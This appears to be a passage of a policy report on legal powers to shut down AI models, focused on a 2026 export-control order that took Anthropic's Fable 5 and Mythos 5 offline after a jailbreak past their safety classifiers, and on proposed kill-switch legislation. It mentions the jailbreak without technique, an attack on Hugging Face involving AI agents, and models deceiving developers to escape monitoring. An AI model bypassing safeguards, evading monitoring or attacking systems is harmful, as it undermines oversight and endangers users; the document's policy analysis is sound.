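Events since then don't much support the fear that officials are too weak. They acted within days in both 2020 and 2023, and the approvals and reports that Dodd-Frank added caused no obvious delay. Hensarling had a better case, since the Treasury helped money market funds before Congress lifted the ban, and the Fed valued bonds above their market price. But he overstated it, because in 2023 the FDIC could not repeat its 2008 industry-wide guarantee on its own authority, and in both emergencies officials set up programmes for many borrowers instead of bailing out one firm through the Fed. The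 strictest limit, the ban on rescuing a single failing company such as AIG, hasn't really been tested, because neither emergency involved the sudden collapse of a giant firm outside ordinary banking.

Congress got the most reliable results when it told officials whose consent they needed and what they had to disclose. Bans on particular methods were easier to avoid because officials could often get a similar result with another power. An AI law would have the same weakness if it limited only one kind of order. For example, if Congress set strict conditions for ordering a model offline but left export controls unchanged, officials could use those controls to cut off the model's foreign users. The developer would then have to decide whether it could keep serving anyone else.

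## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone that night. Mythos 5 returned for some American organisations after two weeks, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. The order worked quickly, but it stated no reasons and probably went beyond what export law allows. A customer challenged it in court but dropped the case once the models returned, so no judge ruled on that question.

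### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to secure their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

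Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified officials several times before the release and they had not objected. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

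Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In Fortune's *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday, June 11, on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

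Some officials were already uneasy. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had told the government it was adding about 50 organisations to the 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

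On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that someone from the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running and no written order in force. The written order arrived more than four hours after the call, although some later accounts, such as the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey it.

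Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The government went from a first warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, about as fast as the Fed moved to lend to AIG in 2008. This was possible only because Anthropic obeyed the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave officials no technical way to switch the models off.

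### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Under the same rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to the country the foreigner comes from (lawyers call this a deemed export). The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco, and many of Anthropic's employees.

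A cloud provider usually identifies its customers only by an email address, an internet address and a registration form. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that providers don't ask for nationality at registration and that people can easily disguise their location. Anthropic couldn't have built a system for checking passports in one evening, though it might have done so with more time.

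Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting the models down completely may also have served a political purpose, since it forced American customers to notice the order. But a company facing prosecution for serving the wrong person had few safer choices that night.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter didn't say why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's version on social media that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export controls as a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026,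 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic had already given its own account on June 12, when it announced the shutdown. It said the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Its review on June 30 found that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and had produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

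These tests suggest that the answers Amazon obtained were not especially dangerous. They don't fully resolve the government's concern, because a technique that extracts harmless answers from a very capable model might also extract harmful ones. Anthropic responds that it had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, to leave a margin for error. In its view, the jailbreak only worked on requests within that margin.

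That is plausible, and officials published no technical evidence against it, but most of the evidence for it comes through Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

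The accounts also conflict over whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. But if officials really allowed only 90 minutes, pausing access was the only realistic option. To fix the problem, Anthropic had to train a new classifier and have it tested, and it announced the result 18 days later.

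Officials may have had a stronger reason for the order. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not explain the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. This would be odd if officials took the suspicion seriously, because Anthropic kept 30 days of Fable 5 customer data partly to investigate jailbreaks.

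Others suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, and an administration official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. That would justify different treatment if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos-level abilities, but the two sides disagreed about whether it had.

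A written explanation would have given outsiders something to check. The need to act quickly doesn't excuse the lack of one, since in 2008 three agencies completed written recommendations and approvals for Wachovia over a weekend. Even if some of the evidence was secret, Commerce could have stated the kind of harm it feared and what Anthropic had to do about it.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

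Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a named export. Commerce can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It has fairly regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previous letter had applied to every foreign national.

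The letter cited two provisions:

- 15 CFR 744.22 is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 USC 4817(b)(1) is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

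The regulation could support a ban on access from China, which Anthropic was already blocking, but probably not a ban on access from a hospital in Britain. The worldwide ban therefore had to rely mainly on the clause about emerging technologies. Commerce had never used that clause against an AI model already on sale, according to the trade site Cyber Security News.

Both provisions also require an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a customer's prompt is not an export under existing rules. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

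Commerce's best reply would probably be the risk of distillation, in which someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this, so the danger is real. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, as the Harvard essay points out. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the object code as a deemed export. Distillation would also be a better reason to limit very heavy use than to bar every foreign customer.

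Commerce's past advice is stronger evidence against the order. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the order went out, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm also notes that a bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

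Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave the government more credit. Writing before the letter's text was public, he called its legal framework "facially plausible" and considered three things the letter might control. Model weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never receive the weights. A model's answers might also count as technology, because the rules define that term to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could fit that definition. He was much less sure that access to a model could itself be an export.

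The theory about answers avoids the release problem, because a user plainly receives the answer. To justify a complete ban, though, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. As the Harvard essay points out, the letter named the models but did not mention particular answers or identify any controlled item that they might help someone build. So Commerce did not make Rozenshtein's most promising argument for the order.

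The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke an exemption for software already widely disseminated. This fits poorly with the essay's main argument, since Anthropic can hardly have disseminated a model that never left its servers. Commerce had a reasonable case for keeping the weights from foreign employees, but a weak case for closing the service to foreign customers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

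### The lawsuit that ended early

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

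In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion LegalTech argued that the order went beyond every law that might have authorised it. The company also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive decides a matter of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

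Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which had represented the company. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on, and the government could again end an order before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

Anthropic was not a party to the case. While its models were still offline, it told reporters that it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. AIG's board had likewise declined to sue over the government's stake in the company and left the challenge to a shareholder. Anthropic was willing to sue the government, since it was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain label in court, and a judge struck that label down in August. In this case, it probably expected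 to get its models back sooner by negotiating.

### What the shutdown cost

Most of the people who lost access were not involved in the dispute. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers had an alternative. But a company whose product depended on Fable 5 got no warning and could not apply for its own exemption.

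Many security specialists thought the order hurt the people it was supposed to protect. More than 80 signed an open letter arguing that comparable tools were available elsewhere and that the shutdown took a tool away from defenders. There was some evidence that comparable tools existed. The UK institute had found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, while the earlier Mythos Preview managed three. The difference is small, but neither result is for Mythos 5.

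*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* suggests what defenders stood to lose. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports that Mythos Preview helped his company fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97 of those flaws. Krikorian concludes that the real shortage is of people to sort and repair them. If he is right, an 18-day gap in finding new flaws may have delayed fewer repairs than Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest.

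The new classifier, still in use after the shutdown, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but Anthropic admits that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The order affected other developers too. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. On June 26, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of customers after a request from the government. The executive order on voluntary testing was still in force, but developers now knew that the government might force their models offline if they declined to take part.

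### Congress and America's allies

A bipartisan group of legislators wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asking for the legal and technical basis of the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites The Washington Post. Congress had no formal role in approving or ending the order, though members introduced bills on AI emergencies soon afterwards.

Politicians abroad treated the order as a warning about relying on American technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation that relies on it could be "unplugged overnight". The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". British politicians also complained about depending on American technology, even though no foreign government was accused of anything.

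The order also conflicted with what Washington wanted for itself. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had said that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which US national security staff depended. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that the government had made Anthropic do this to America's allies. The order caused resentment because it treated allies and adversaries alike, whereas much of the resentment when Britain froze Landsbanki's assets in 2008 came from the name of the anti-terrorism law it used.

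### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. In theory the company could apply for licences through a Commerce Department website, but that system approved exports individually, so it was little use to a service with hundreds of millions of customers. The practical way to get the models back online was to negotiate.

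On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. The model released first had fewer safeguards, but officials knew who would use it. Anthropic could also enforce a list of organisations, unlike a rule about nationality.

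A third letter lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which neither side had on June 12.

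The table compares the order with the two main stop orders of 2008.

| | US short-selling ban, 2008 | British freeze on Landsbanki, 2008 | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Overnight | 10 minutes | Less than five hours |
| Publication | Public from the start | Reached Parliament the same day | Private; Bloomberg published the text four days later |
| First relief for bystanders | Exemptions for market makers from the start | A general licence the next day | Exemptions for selected organisations after 14 days |
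| Time limit and ending | 30-day limit; ended after three weeks | Parliament approved it after 20 days; the Treasury revoked it in 2009 | No time limit; Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

Commerce acted about as quickly as the financial authorities had, but it took much longer to help people who had done nothing wrong. It could have exempted allied governments' testing bodies, for example, without deciding whether Anthropic was right about the jailbreak.

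The June 30 letter lets Commerce bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for this and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Lutnick addressed it to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, instead of Amodei, with whom the administration had clashed. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Brown's conversations with officials helped repair the relationship, and by September Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". A developer with no one officials liked dealing with would have had no formal procedure to rely on.

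## Which laws let a government halt an AI system now, and what would new bills add?

As of December 2026, no American law written for AI lets an official order a company to stop running a model. Officials who want to halt one have to use a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did in June. The European Union, South Korea, Vietnam and China have laws that let officials suspend or withdraw AI systems, but several are slow or leave it unclear who should act. The AI Kill Switch Act would create an American power for this purpose. It has not left committee, and as drafted it probably would not have applied to either of the summer's two best-known cases.

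### What American officials could borrow

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry in the interests of "national defense", a phrase that Congress has repeatedly widened. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the Institute for Law & AI, ranks it first among the laws that might apply to AI. In theory the government could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that meet its safety conditions, or order a developer that fails them to put other work first. The second option comes close to a stop order, since the developer could not train a model on processors it had to use for other work. But Congress wrote the Act to increase production. Officials used it during the coronavirus pandemic to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, and they have not used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War. A court might well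 doubt that the Act also lets officials forbid a company from making something.

The Act's power to demand information looks more useful in an emergency. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report safety test results, but President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Officials had previously used the power mostly to survey defence industries, and Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that it lets the government make a company hand over a model for testing. Asking a company to report what its model did in a recent incident is a much smaller demand. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, though Ball and Frazier still treated the Act as available in May 2026.

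The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block or regulate many dealings with foreigners once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It might support an order to cut off a foreign customer, but it is poorly suited to an American model that malfunctions at home. Relying on a broad reading of the Act became riskier in February 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. Given that ruling, a court is unlikely to read into the Act an unstated power to take an American product away from American customers.

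Six of the nine justices agreed on that reading of the text. They split over the major questions doctrine, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). The argument that Legion LegalTech drew from that doctrine is therefore less secure than the result suggests. The case also shows that a doubtful emergency measure can last a long time in court. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many AI incidents would be over long before such a decision.

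Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire communication facilities in war or under threat of war. An aggressive reading would count a data centre that answers requests over fibre-optic cables as a wire communication facility. The Institute for Law & AI counts the section among the less promising options, and Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject both it and IEEPA as a basis for compulsory testing before release. Switching off a data centre is closer to what section 606 describes than a testing scheme is, but it would require war or the threat of war and would also stop the work of everyone else using the data centre.

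Export controls remain the most practical of the borrowed powers. The Institute for Law & AI describes one rule that might avoid the argument over whether answering a prompt is an export. It requires an American company to get a licence before it "supports" certain activities, including the development of biological weapons and the work of some countries' military intelligence services. Support includes any service that the company knows may assist those activities. Commerce can enforce the rule with the same kind of private letter it sent Anthropic. The rule would suit an order to cut off particular dangerous customers, but it could hardly justify a worldwide shutdown, because almost none of a model's users are involved in these activities. Export rules also generally exclude software that its developer has made public, so they don't cover most open-weight models (those whose weights anyone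 can download).

Under an existing emergency power for computer attacks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, gains extra authority when a "significant incident" has occurred or is about to. Ball and Frazier suggest that the release of a model with strong hacking skills could qualify as one. Officials could then act on a prediction, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow. But the extra authority they describe only lets CISA spend money on helping potential victims find and repair weaknesses. Like most of the 2008 powers, it is a form of support that doesn't let officials restrain anyone.

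### Executive promises and state reporting laws

The American documents that do mention AI by name don't address stopping it. President Trump's June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models and doesn't cover models already in use. It gives security tasks to five senior officials without naming a leader, as Perez observes, and none of them issued the order that took Fable 5 offline a week later. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this helps only after a break-in has happened.

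On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends four layers of controls: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding". It has no penalties and contains nothing about halting a system.

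California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, whose revised version takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. One example is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Neither law lets the state interrupt the model, but the reports could still matter in an emergency because they may be the first evidence any official receives. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI policy worldwide.

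California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training run and any copies or variants they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### What officials elsewhere can order

The table draws on Perez's account of the foreign laws.

| Law | What officials may order | Trigger |
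|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 79 | A national authority may require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and must act itself if the company does not | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules; the company gets at most 15 working days |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | The European Commission may require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Enforcement of the Act's rules for these models; a developer that refuses faces a fine |
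| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, article 60 | The head of any central agency may require an emergency shutdown | Preventing imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, article 12 | State agencies may require temporary suspension, recall or reassessment | A serious incident, "when necessary" |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023, article 21 | Regulators may suspend a service | The company refuses to correct a fault, or the circumstances are serious |

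Article 93 is the European power that best fits a case like Fable 5, because it applies to the underlying model, not just to a product built on it. The fine for refusing can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez dates the Act's neighbouring provisions on risky systems from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, so European officials have had only four months to use these powers. They are better suited to a dangerous product than to a crisis, because the deadline of 15 working days, or three weeks, is longer than the entire shutdown of Fable 5, although an authority may set a shorter one.

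Article 82 gives officials a separate power over high-risk systems that obey the rules but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Officials can require "all appropriate measures" without accusing anyone of a violation. This matters in an emergency, when nobody may know yet whether a developer did something wrong.

The EU Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but the person entitled to press it works for the organisation using the system. No public authority can press it or order anyone to do so. A company using such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and must then inform the supplier and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

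South Korea's clause reads most like an emergency power. A company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company whose system has no such function. Every central agency holds the power, which makes it uncertain that any of them would prepare to use it. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

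Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply. During that time, the authorities can still request a suspension if they find a risk of serious harm. This is the one case in which they need not wait for an incident.

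China's powers to halt an AI service come from its system for controlling information online. Regulators usually suspend a service after warnings and an order to correct the fault have failed. Rules that took effect in July 2026 for chatbots that imitate people go further by requiring a company that discovers a major security threat to limit the chatbot's functions or stop the service, and to keep the records.

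### Seven laws out of forty

Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company policies he or she reviewed. Five are the laws in the table and South Korea's newer AI law, and the sixth is the Chinese rules on human-like chatbots. The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, is hardly an emergency measure, since it requires a developer to cancel the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

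The figure understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the 40 are state laws on companion chatbots, and 12 are international texts, technical standards and company or industry commitments, most of them voluntary. Nearly half of the remaining 15 contain a binding requirement.

Perez found that only the EU Act, South Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system while it is running, and in the EU private parties hold that power. The other laws provide for closing a service or removing a user's right to it. Only article 93 of the EU Act applies to the general-purpose model underlying a system. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety policies that set conditions for delaying a model's development or release, but Perez found no commitment to interrupt a model already in use.

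### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover companies that offer an AI system to others through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

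The revenue test could exclude the models that officials worry about. Fable 5 was three days old when Commerce acted, and it had earned nothing in 2025. A court might read "such technology" to mean all of a company's large models together, which would cover Anthropic, but the wording is ambiguous. The cost test will eventually miss models of the same size, as cheaper computing brings their cost below $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix both problems, because the bill requires new definitions of the covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that.

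Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to make each covered company maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

When writing this rule, the Secretary must consider graduated responses, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers who depend on it to an earlier version or a backup. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This is the most sensible part of the bill, because a company that had prepared an earlier version could obey an order without cutting off service to hospitals or power companies. But the Secretary only has to consider these measures, and could issue a rule that leaves them out.

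Once a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order any proportionate action, including the four above. The company must obey the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must then verify this through an audit, inspection or similar check. No other proposal in Perez's survey requires a company to preserve this evidence, which would let investigators work out what went wrong. Keeping the weights would also let the company restore the model if the order proved mistaken. However, the bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to give the company reasons, and the lack of reasons was one of the main faults of the June order.

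Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long for an emergency power. An escaped agent could do all its damage in that time, and the Secretary might first learn of it from the news.

A company that broke the bill's rules could be liable for up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order for up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from its model in:

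$500 million ÷ $20 million per day = 25 days

The Secretary must give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine, so a fine could not stop a model that night. The Secretary may also ask the Attorney General to sue. Under a later clause, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty report, but read literally, the clause would also excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within 30 days.

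The review clause lets only the company subject to the order seek reconsideration and go to court. A customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another legal basis to sue. The bill doesn't specify how closely judges should examine the Secretary's decision. They would probably apply the ordinary test for agency actions, which includes whether the order was arbitrary, and the proportionality requirement would give them something definite to examine.

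The list of covered incidents is the biggest problem, because it probably leaves out both the June jailbreak, a flaw that researchers had found, and the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved in the attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the attacker as a combination of a GPT model and an unreleased one, so lawyers could still argue that part of it was covered.

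### What happens to the bill in January

Lieu introduced the bill on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. By October 19, twelve members of the U.S. House had joined him as cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and there had been no vote. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise it will lapse, and he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027.

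Lieu will be in a stronger position then, because Democrats won both houses in November and House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. It would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The bill could supply the evidence an emergency order needs, but nothing in his description suggests it would replace the shutdown power.

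It might conflict with the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill. As introduced, that bill would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. But according to a summary one of its sponsors published in November, the bill would instead keep state laws that protect people more. A third House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct the government's standards agency to develop ways to track AI agents, identify who runs them and withdraw their access (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

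The Senate has made no more progress. In September the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to give people a way to shut their systems down. A single objection defeats such a request, and Rand Paul objected, so the failure is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. Two weeks earlier, Warner had explained the delay to the Associated Press: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (interview in Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

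A bill that passed Congress would still need President Trump's signature. Before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, although AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

### Amodei's plan for controls before release

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers of the most capable models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

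Most of this is ordinary regulation and would operate before anything went wrong. It would cover unreleased models, which the Lieu bill does not. Evaluators already inside a company would also know far more during an incident than officials who had to start with a subpoena. But it would not by itself establish what officials may do about a model that millions of people are using. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had addressed that point in June. It calls for the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The two ideas work better together, because regular inspection would make emergency orders rarer and better informed.

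*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a rich developer can afford tests and waiting periods more easily than a smaller rival can. But the proposed rules would apply to frontier developers, including Anthropic, and the power to block training could seriously harm its business. Congress should judge each rule by whom it burdens, regardless of Amodei's motives.

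### Objections to a shutdown power

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC News, in an interview that Giella quotes, that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July attack supports him on one point, because Hugging Face halted the intrusion. It also suggests that monitoring would have helped more than a shutdown order, since for four days nobody knew whose agents were involved. But Gates addresses only whether people are technically able to shut a system down. A company may be able to switch off its model and refuse, and then it matters whether an official can lawfully order it to do so.

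Rand Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before it understands the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). Bolt (2026) says in the full title of *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* that he was right. Paul has a point about passing a bill without a vote or debate, and the muddled clause on court review in the 2008 rescue law is good evidence for it. But if Congress does nothing until a serious incident, it will probably write the law in the same kind of panic as in 2008.

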